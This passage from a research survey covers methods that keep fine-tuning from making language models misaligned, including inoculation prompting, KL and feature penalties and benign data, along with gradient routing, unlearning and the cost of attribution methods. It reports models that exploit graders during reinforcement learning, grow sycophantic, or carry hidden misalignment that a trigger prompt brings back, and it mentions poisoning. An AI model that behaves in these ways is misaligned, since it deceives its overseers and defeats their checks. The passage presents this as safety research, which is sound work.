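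Wichers and colleagues trained Qwen-2-7B on programming solutions that passed the one visible test by cheating. The model cheated less and solved more problems correctly with inoculation than without it. With two of the four prompts, it solved more than it had before training, presumably because it still learned Python syntax and how to follow instructions from the dishonest solutions. In most of their experiments, prompts that elicited more of the unwanted behaviour before training protected better against it, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. A developer can use this to choose between prompts, but small changes in wording can matter. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" protected a model from sycophancy far better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct".

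Inoculation therefore works only if someone can describe the trait and the model follows the description. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that prompts asking for bad advice or general misalignment often fail to elicit either, perhaps because the model refuses. Wichers and colleagues also saw signs that protection weakens over longer training. Inoculation does little about a trait the model already has. Grant and colleagues continued training an already evil model on evil data. Compared with continuing without protection, steering lowered the model's score by 61 points, and inoculation with three alternating prompts lowered it by 0.7. A single fixed prompt did somewhat better in a similar test.

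Anthropic has used inoculation in reinforcement learning for its production models. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that when a model learned to exploit its graders during reinforcement learning, it also became broadly misaligned. According to Dubiński and colleagues, inoculation substantially reduced that misalignment.

### Penalties and benign data

A developer who doesn't know which trait to expect can discourage change in general. The usual way is to add a penalty to the loss:

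L = L_SFT + λ D_KL

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's next-token probabilities on the training data have moved from the original model's. λ sets the strength of the penalty. A related penalty, LDIFS, measures how far the activations have moved. Another option is to mix benign examples into the data.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared these methods with steering and inoculation on Qwen2.5-7B. They mixed in 5% benign conversations, chosen either at random or by how much better an aligned model predicts the answer than misaligned models do:

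score = (L_misaligned − L_aligned) / L_aligned

The highest-scoring examples are the ones hardest for a misaligned model to imitate. Many of these were refusals, and training on them made the model's answers less coherent, so the team filtered them out. The misaligned models were trained on subjects other than the one being tested, so the method doesn't require knowing what is wrong with the new data.

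The table gives their results for bad medical advice. The middle column represents whatever a developer wants the data to teach. The last column comes from a separate, harmless task, arithmetic in which the symbols for the operations have swapped meanings:

| Method | Misaligned answers to general questions | Bad answers to medical questions | Correct answers in swapped arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
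| Ordinary fine-tuning | 19.8% | 51.7% | 30.0% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 35.8% | 0.0% |
| LDIFS | 20.2% | 51.3% | 29.4% |
| Preventative steering | 0.2% | 29.7% | 34.9% |
| Inoculation prompting | 9.8% | 52.5% | 34.6% |
| Random benign data | 4.4% | 52.0% | 28.5% |
| Selected benign data | 1.5% | 52.4% | 36.1% |

Each figure comes from a single training run, so the small differences mean little. The KL penalty prevented the model from learning the swapped arithmetic at all, because the task requires answers to which the original model assigns very low probability. The penalty did not prevent learning when the task was answering questions in Faroese, a language that was probably rare in the model's original training data.

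Preventative steering was the most effective method at preventing misalignment, but it failed in reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning on school maths problems raised the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model from 66% to 91%, but with the evil vector added at strength 5, accuracy fell to 38%. The model has to write its own answers during this training, and the vector probably made those answers worse. Inoculation and benign data did not cause this problem. Kaczér and colleagues consider selected benign data the best method overall.

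### Penalising particular features

A penalty can also apply only to the features that cause the unwanted behaviour. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, first let Llama-3.1-8B become misaligned by fine-tuning it on bad financial advice. They then picked 20 SAE features that could both cause and reduce misalignment in steering tests. Finally, they fine-tuned the original model again with the loss

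L = L_SFT + λ Σₖ max(0, zₖ − zₖ,original)²

where zₖ is the strength of feature k. The penalty is zero unless training strengthens a feature beyond its original level. For features that misalignment weakens, the two terms inside the brackets change places.

Without the penalty, 40% of answers to the test questions were misaligned. A moderate penalty reduced this to 21%, and a very strong one to 2.8%, though it also made 12% of answers incoherent. Freezing the layers after the penalised one gave a similar reduction without the incoherence. The same 20 features also worked for other kinds of bad training data. Over six datasets, misalignment fell by 93% on average, while the bad advice the models were being trained to give became only 4% less frequent. In the paper's comparison, this was a better trade-off than the KL penalty, inoculation or preventative steering.

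Misalignment gradually returned with longer training, even under strong penalties. Freezing the later layers didn't prevent this, but replacing the penalised layer's activations with the original model's did. A new search of that layer found other features that could cause misalignment. The model had apparently learned the same behaviour through features that the penalty didn't cover.

For an entanglement, the model often needs to keep the concept and merely stop using it for a certain decision. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, call this a constraint on reliance. A hiring model may recognise an applicant's gender, for example, but its score should not depend on it. They penalise the square of a measure ν of how much the output changes when the activation varies along the concept's direction:

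L = L_task + λ E[ν²]

They applied the penalty to preference data that made models sycophantic even though no single pair showed sycophancy, so an investigator would have found nothing to delete. The penalty reduced sycophancy in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and preserved their general abilities. Approaches that changed only the data or the loss had failed.

Fel and colleagues found that training against a direction can move the concept to another direction, remove it from the layer, or leave it in a form that no linear probe detects. In most of their experiments, a newly fitted probe could still detect the concept. A team that trains this way should therefore fit a new probe afterwards rather than rely on the one it trained against.

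### Behaviour that returns with the right prompt

These methods can also leave the hidden misalignment that Dubiński and colleagues found with the educational dataset. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and benign chat. Even with 90% insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned. When they asked for the answers as a Python string, the rate was 25.0%, and still 22.3% with only 20% insecure code. Kaczér and colleagues tested their mixtures mainly on the standard questions and variants in a few formats, so their low rates may hide similar behaviour.

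Inoculation can leave the same problem. One dataset contains 90 innocuous facts from Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner, all in an unusual answer format. After ordinary training on it, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler in 31% of answers when asked in that format. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated ten models with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", and seven of them then gave their name as Hitler in at most 1% of answers. When the inoculation prompt was present, those seven gave the name almost every time. Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", often brought the behaviour back.

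The leak is smaller when the model trains on answers it wrote itself under the inoculation prompt, because the prompt already explains those answers well. In an experiment with false trivia answers, GPT-4.1 trained on its own answers gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time under the inoculation prompt, compared with 21.6% when trained on another model's answers. This may make inoculation safer in reinforcement learning, where models learn from their own answers.

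These triggers don't mean that inoculation merely teaches the model to connect the trait with a particular prompt. If it did, any distinctive prompt would protect equally well, but in experiments by Grant and colleagues, training with random or neutral prompts left at least 95% of the evil behaviour in place. A team that uses inoculation or benign data should still test the model with the inoculation prompt, its opposite and the format of the training examples.

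### Storing a concept in removable parameters

With gradient routing, the developer decides which parameters learn from which examples, so that it can later delete what they learned. *Gradient Routing* (2024) describes the general method, which multiplies gradients by masks that depend on the training example. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) develops a version called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM) and uses it to remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. SGTM reserves a few parameters in each layer for biology and treats the examples in three ways:

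- On biology articles, it updates only the reserved parameters.
- On a random tenth of the other articles, it sets the reserved parameters to zero, so that the rest of the model learns to work without them.
- On the remaining articles, it trains all the parameters normally.

Deleting the reserved parameters after training removes most of the knowledge of biology. According to *Beyond Data Filtering*, this method preserves other knowledge better than filtering does for the same loss of biology knowledge, tolerates mislabelled articles, and is hard to reverse by fine-tuning. It makes training somewhat less efficient.

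The developer has to choose the concept and label examples of it before training begins, so routing can't repair a finished model. Like filtering, routing is better suited to removing a whole subject than to breaking a link between two subjects the model needs.

### Entanglement makes unlearning more costly

If nobody prepared for the removal, a developer can try unlearning, which trains a finished model to forget something. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024) found that this works worse when the examples to forget and those to keep have similar internal representations. Image generators show a similar pattern. In *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026), erasing "horse" visibly spoiled pictures of donkeys and zebras. But comparing different sets of examples doesn't isolate the effect of entanglement, because some examples may be harder to forget for other reasons.

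In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) varied the model while keeping the examples and unlearning methods the same. They trained six models with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia, using SGTM for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the training steps. They used SGTM only to separate biology from everything else, so they did not delete the reserved parameters. On three measures of distance between average activations, more SGTM moved biology further from everything else, with the largest change between 40% and 60%.

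They then made each model forget biology in three ways. Weighted gradient ascent (WGA) raises the loss on biology articles while lowering it on others. Weight divergence regularisation (WDR) trains on the other articles while pushing the parameters away from their original values. Representation misdirection (RMU) pushes the activations for biology articles towards random directions and holds the others in place. The researchers compared the damage to other knowledge at the point where the loss on biology had risen by 0.4:

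| Unlearning method | Damage in the most entangled model, relative to the most disentangled |
|---|---|
| WGA | about 4 times |
| RMU | about 4 times |
| WDR | 1.3 times |

For WDR, the margins of error overlap. For RMU, the damage was tiny in every model, and the model with 20% SGTM did about as well as the most disentangled ones, so the relation isn't perfectly regular.

Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that SGTM may change more than entanglement. For example, it may change where the model stores its knowledge, since it is designed to concentrate biology in a few parameters. That could make biology easier to remove even if its representations still overlapped with others. A further test could compare models that concentrate biology to the same degree but differ in how much its representations overlap with others.

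## What each method costs and how far it scales

The compute needed to trace an entanglement depends on the size of the model, the amount of training data, the number of queries, and the number of models retrained to confirm the result. Claims that a method scales usually concern only one or two of these. For example, researchers may have applied the method to a 70-billion-parameter model but searched only the fine-tuning data, or searched trillions of tokens without testing whether the text they found had any effect on the model.

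### Scoring a fine-tuning dataset

Kowal and colleagues timed four methods on 1,000 training examples. The table uses their rates to estimate the time for 378,000 examples, the size of the OLMo 2 preference dataset, and for a billion documents. The times for the two influence methods exclude the time needed to fit the inverse Hessian, which a team does once per model.

| Method | 1,000 examples | 378,000 examples | One billion documents |
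|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 1,161 seconds | 122 hours | 37 years |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 seconds | 123 hours | 37 years |
| Projection difference | 142 seconds | 15 hours | 4.5 years |
| Vector filter | 57 seconds | 6 hours | 1.8 years |

The estimates in the last column are probably too low, because web documents are often longer than fine-tuning examples. Better software may narrow the 20-fold gap between influence functions and the vector filter. Computing a gradient takes only about three times as much arithmetic as running the model forwards, so much of the gap probably comes from processing the gradients afterwards.

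In Goodfire's article on OLMo 2, Xiao and Aranguri report the costs of a real investigation. Ranking the 378,000 pairs with their probe took about 12 hours on an H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, or $30 at $2.50 an hour. The gradient method took 128 hours ($320), and GPT-5-mini's toxicity ratings cost $500. The probe reads two responses per pair, so it took about 0.057 seconds per response, the same as Kowal's vector filter. The agreement is partly luck, but it suggests that these rates are typical for a 7-billion-parameter model.

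The $30 doesn't include building the probe. To find their 150 prompts, Xiao and Aranguri started with 8,000 harmful requests. For each request, they sampled 100 answers from each version of the model both with and without the formatting instruction, then had GPT-5-mini score all 3.2 million answers. If scoring an answer costs as much as rating a response in the dataset, the scoring alone would cost about $2,100. The gradient method used the same 150 prompts, so only the toxicity ratings avoid this expense. A team that already has bad answers collected from users' complaints could avoid most of it too.

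### What more hardware changes

Each example's score is independent of the others, so a team can divide the data among many chips. If Kowal's rates are for one chip comparable to an H100, influence functions would take 37 years to score a billion documents on one chip, but about two weeks on a thousand. The vector filter would take 16 hours on a thousand chips. The total cost would be the same however many chips the team used, roughly $800,000 for influence functions and $40,000 for the vector filter.

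Work on large models is harder to divide among chips. When Quirke and colleagues collected gradients for a 12-billion-parameter model, they had to split the model itself across several chips, which then spend part of their time exchanging data. Extra chips also can't run the steps of a training run in parallel, because each step starts from the result of the one before. MAGIC, the most accurate method in their comparison, has to go back through the whole run step by step. Their version can use less compute by using more disk space. For a run of 10,000 steps, storing on the order of 100 intermediate states keeps the compute roughly proportional to the length of the run.

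### Answering many queries

Investigators rarely run just one query, since they may want to try different wordings or trace a second behaviour they find along the way. Storing the training gradients makes later queries much faster, but the storage needed can be enormous. Investigators can instead discard each gradient after comparing it with the current query, which needs little storage but means recomputing every gradient for the next query.

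*LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) measured both approaches on GPT-2 with 233,000 training examples. EK-FAC, which recomputes the gradients, needed 2.1 gigabytes of storage and took 20 hours to answer 487 queries. LoGra, which stores compressed gradients, needed 575 gigabytes and took three and a half minutes, 96% of it spent reading gradients from disk.

LoRIF shrinks the stored gradients. A compressed gradient for one layer is a table of numbers, for example 32 by 32. LoRIF approximates the table as the product of one column and one row, so it stores 64 numbers instead of 1,024. *Follow the Gradient* (2026), which traces losses of safety back to training data, uses the same format. The approximation loses information, but the saved space allows a larger table, and Li and colleagues found that the larger table more than makes up for the loss.

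They tested the method on the fine-tuning data of OLMo 3 7B and of Apertus-70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters. Retraining these models many times was out of the question, so they used the tail-patch score. It measures how much the probability of the queried text rises after one additional training step on the top-ranked examples:

| Model | Method | Storage (gigabytes) | Time for 1,000 queries | Tail-patch score |
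|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | Comparing activations | 17 | 7 seconds | 0.14% |
| OLMo 3 7B | LoGra | 1,639 | 782 seconds | 0.55% |
| OLMo 3 7B | LoRIF, small | 81 | 36 seconds | 0.50% |
| OLMo 3 7B | LoRIF, large | 647 | 470 seconds | 0.99% |
| Apertus-70B | LoGra | 1,815 | 1,088 seconds | 0.18% |
| Apertus-70B | LoRIF, large | 1,335 | 844 seconds | 0.39% |

The Apertus run covers 3.8 million examples, so model size and fine-tuning dataset size no longer rule out influence functions. Computing the gradients still takes a full pass over the data, which Li and colleagues shortened by truncating long examples. They leave pretraining data to future work.

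### Attribution over pretraining data

TrackStar, which Chang and colleagues published in 2024, remains the reference point for pretraining. They stored a compressed gradient for each of the 365 million passages in their model's training data. The 87-terabyte index can be reused for any later query. On 5,415 factual questions, one training step on a top-ranked passage raised the probability of the answer by 2.11% on average, compared with 0.83% for passages retrieved with BM25.

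*Olmo 3* (2025) reports a main pretraining mix of 5.9 trillion tokens, 37 times TrackStar's 160 billion. An index like TrackStar's would take up about 3.2 petabytes for this mix. LoRIF's format might make it 20 times smaller, but building the index would still require computing gradients for all 5.9 trillion tokens.

Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026) avoid parameter gradients in *STRIDE*. They draw about 1,000 overlapping random subsets from the training examples. For each subset, they train a small add-on that changes the finished model's predictions roughly as further training on that subset would. To trace an answer, they switch on one add-on at a time and record how much the loss on the answer falls. They then look for the smallest set of influential examples that explains all the measurements. In their tests with models of up to 1.38 billion parameters, STRIDE predicted the results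 of retraining better than the strongest gradient methods and was over 12 times as fast.

A thousand measurements normally can't determine the influence of 11.4 million examples, the number in STRIDE's largest experiment. This becomes possible when only k of the n examples matter, because the number of subsets needed then grows as k log(n/k). That expression is about 617 for k = 50 and about 9,300 for an entanglement that a thousand examples support, so STRIDE seems better suited to tracing a fact with few sources than a habit that much of the data reinforces. It also assumes that the effects of examples add up, which fails when the data are redundant. *GRASP* (2026) drops that assumption and predicts the effect of removing a whole subset, using compressed features to keep the computation manageable for pretraining data.

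### Windows, samples and smaller models

Most teams reduce the size of the problem instead. Chen, Luo and Pan scored only the data from the part of pretraining in which an attention head appeared. This requires saved checkpoints that show when the head appeared, and it leaves out any earlier data that helped make that possible.

Other studies score only a sample of the training data. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) traces the outputs of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by scoring 99,642 sequences, about 51 million tokens, from a public web collection. The model is only assumed to have trained on that collection. If the cause is widespread, a sample can reveal what kind of text matters, but it will usually miss a cause confined to a few documents. Souly and colleagues implanted an association with about 250 documents, and a random sample of one document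 in a thousand would contain none of them 78% of the time.

The third shortcut is to trace the behaviour in a smaller model. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, trained language models with 40 to 760 million parameters on ten different datasets and checked whether the datasets that gave a small model a low loss did the same for the largest model. Models with 57 million parameters, trained with 175 times less compute than the largest, were mostly good predictors. They were useful even on tests where they did no better than guessing. At 370 times less compute, the agreement weakened on two of the six tests, both question-answering.

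That experiment compares whole datasets, but an investigator needs to rank individual examples. Khaddaj and colleagues tested small models' scores for individual examples only with image classifiers. On ImageNet, scores from a model 1,000 times smaller predicted the large model's behaviour almost as well as its own scores did, with a correlation of 0.19 compared with 0.21. When they used small language models to choose training data for the largest one, the benefit began to shrink once the small model used a quarter of the compute.

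The evidence for using a smaller model to rank data is less encouraging for entanglements. Paulo and colleagues found only moderate agreement, and sometimes none, between different models' rankings of bad advice. A small model may also lack the entanglement. Among the open models in Schreiber and Goldstein's study, insecure code consistently misaligned only very large ones. A team should check that the smaller model shows the behaviour before ranking anything.

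### The price of confirmation

*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* gives an unusually complete account of the work needed to confirm influence estimates by retraining. The researchers trained five small models, with 67 million parameters each, on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia. For each of 15 grammatical patterns, they used influence functions to find the 60,000 most influential sentences that don't contain the pattern. They then retrained the models without those sentences, and again without random sentences of matching length and word frequency.

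Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing random ones for every pattern in all five models, by a median of about 12 percentage points. It also lowered accuracy more than removing sentences chosen by BM25. This is some of the strongest evidence that influence functions find text that matters. The researchers trained 275 models to get it, which took about 5,700 hours on H100 chips, or about $14,000 at Goodfire's price. Computing the influence scores took 190 hours on less powerful chips, so testing them took about 30 times as many chip-hours as computing them.

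Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters when the data stay the same, so the same experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model would take about 600,000 hours and cost $1.5 million, even though 2.4 million sentences is a tiny corpus for a model of that size. A team investigating one entanglement needs far fewer than 275 runs, but even two pretraining runs are beyond most budgets. A fine-tuning run on a few thousand examples, however, is short enough to repeat dozens of times.

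The tail-patch score takes almost no compute by comparison, but it measures how training the finished model on a passage once more changes it, not whether the model would have the link without that passage.

### Limits that money does not remove

Lack of access can also block these methods, regardless of compute. Outsiders can't search pretraining data that a company keeps secret, so Vetter and colleagues used a substitute corpus. Outsiders also can't compute gradients or activations for a model that is available only through a company's interface.

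Feature-based methods require an SAE for the model. A team that has the weights and the money can train one, but its features may not include the concept the investigator needs, as Casademunt's team found when it could not separate subject-verb agreement from pronouns.

Reinforcement learning poses a deeper problem because the model writes its own training data. Quirke and colleagues' software can compute the gradient of a reinforcement-learning loss, so a team that saved the answers and their rewards can at least score each answer's influence. But influence functions estimate the effect of removing one example while all the others stay the same. In reinforcement learning, removing an early answer changes the model, which then writes different answers for the rest of training. The main cause may also be the reward rather than any example, as it apparently was in OpenAI's goblin case.

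Vetter and colleagues raise a similar concern about models that keep learning after release. Filtering pretraining data may do less for such a model, because it keeps acquiring data that nobody had when it was built.

### Building attribution into the model

A developer can also plan for these questions before training begins. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, a model from the company Guide Labs. They first built a library of over 33,000 concepts and trained an annotator to label every chunk of the training data with the concepts it contains. The model has to express its predictions through those concepts. Just before the output, an extra module rewrites the activation as

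h = k + u + ε

where k is a weighted sum of the labelled concepts, u is a weighted sum of further concepts that the model learned without labels, and ε is whatever remains. The output layer is linear, so each part's contribution to the score of a token is exact. An investigator could read off how much a goblin concept contributed to an answer about tax, for example. Whatever passes through u and ε has no such label.

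The module accounts for 4% of the parameters. Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of the average of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. Madsen and colleagues also found that the interpretability constraints reduced performance by a small amount that stayed the same as they scaled up the models.

The model comes with an index for tracing data, which holds about 11 billion chunks, or 1.5 trillion tokens. Each chunk takes 64 bytes, compared with about 262,000 bytes for a passage in TrackStar's index, so the index fits into 808 gigabytes. In a test with 1,000 chunks from the index, a search returned the original chunk among its top ten results 96.8% of the time.

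However, the index finds similar text but doesn't estimate influence. Its vectors come from the annotator, not from Steerling-8B, so they would be the same whatever model had trained on the data. The concept labels may be more useful for tracing entanglements than the search. Since every chunk has them, an investigator could count how often two concepts occur together, even when no particular words identify those concepts. The counts would produce candidate entanglements, which the team would still have to test by retraining. None of this helps with a model already trained in the ordinary way.

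### Should attribution steer pretraining?

So far, attribution has been used to explain finished models. In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should use it to choose the next model's training data. They want researchers to identify what made certain documents influential, turn that property into a rule for selecting data, and test the rule on new data. Applying the rule would require no further gradients, so the compute used to find it could be spread over many models. They don't recommend simply training more on the most influential documents, because a document that helped a model learn something may be useless once the model has learned it, and a ranking applies only to the run that produced it.

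Matlin and colleagues' main example is IF-Guide, Coalson and colleagues' method of penalising toxic tokens. Penalising the tokens that the team selected with a 160-million-parameter model also reduced toxicity in models of up to a billion parameters. But Matlin and colleagues point out that all of these models were trained on the same text. The experiment doesn't show that a small model's selections would also work for larger models trained on another corpus, or that IF-Guide beats a simple toxicity classifier once the compute for the influence functions is included.

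Matlin and colleagues also discuss objections to their position. Developers may be able to settle the question with less compute by training small models with and without a kind of data and comparing them directly, or by filtering documents by how well a small model predicts them. Influence estimates also depend on the choice of query and contain large approximation errors, so a rule may fail because of a bad estimate rather than a wrong idea. And a map of which data produce which behaviour would help someone who wants to poison a model. Matlin and colleagues accept that their position fails if rules derived from attribution don't beat the simpler ways of selecting data when tested on new data with the same total compute, including the compute spent on finding the rules.

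Nobody has run that comparison, and attempts to turn a ranking of influential examples into an explanation have had mixed results. Chen, Luo and Pan succeeded with induction heads, which they strengthened using text generated from descriptions of the influential examples. But Paulo and colleagues found no satisfactory explanation of what makes some bad advice more influential. Whether the proposal works for entanglements depends on whether that failure is typical.

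### Scale and evidence compared

The largest runs have the weakest evidence that the data they found had any effect, mainly because retraining becomes unaffordable first:

| Method | Largest use | Reported cost | Evidence that the data matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact text search (Liu and colleagues) | 32 billion parameters, 4.6 trillion tokens | 4.5 seconds per answer | None; finds matching text |
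| Built-in index (Madsen and colleagues) | 8 billion parameters, 1.5 trillion tokens | 808 gigabytes | None; finds similar text |
| TrackStar (Chang and colleagues) | 8 billion parameters, 160 billion tokens | 87 terabytes | One extra training step |
| LoRIF (Li and colleagues) | 70 billion parameters, 3.8 million fine-tuning examples | 0.3 to 1.3 terabytes | One extra training step; retraining only for GPT-2 |
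| STRIDE (Dagli and colleagues) | 1.38 billion parameters, 11.4 million examples | Over 12 times as fast as the strongest alternatives | Retraining on random subsets |
| MAGIC (Quirke and colleagues) | 7 billion parameters, 130 million fine-tuning tokens | Requires rerunning the training | Retraining without the top 10% of tokens |
| Probe (Goodfire) | 7 billion parameters, 378,000 preference pairs | $30, plus building the probe | Retraining without the top pairs |
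| EK-FAC (*Where's the Indirect Evidence?*) | 67 million parameters, 2.4 million sentences | 190 chip-hours, plus 5,700 for retraining | 270 models retrained with data removed, including matched random controls |
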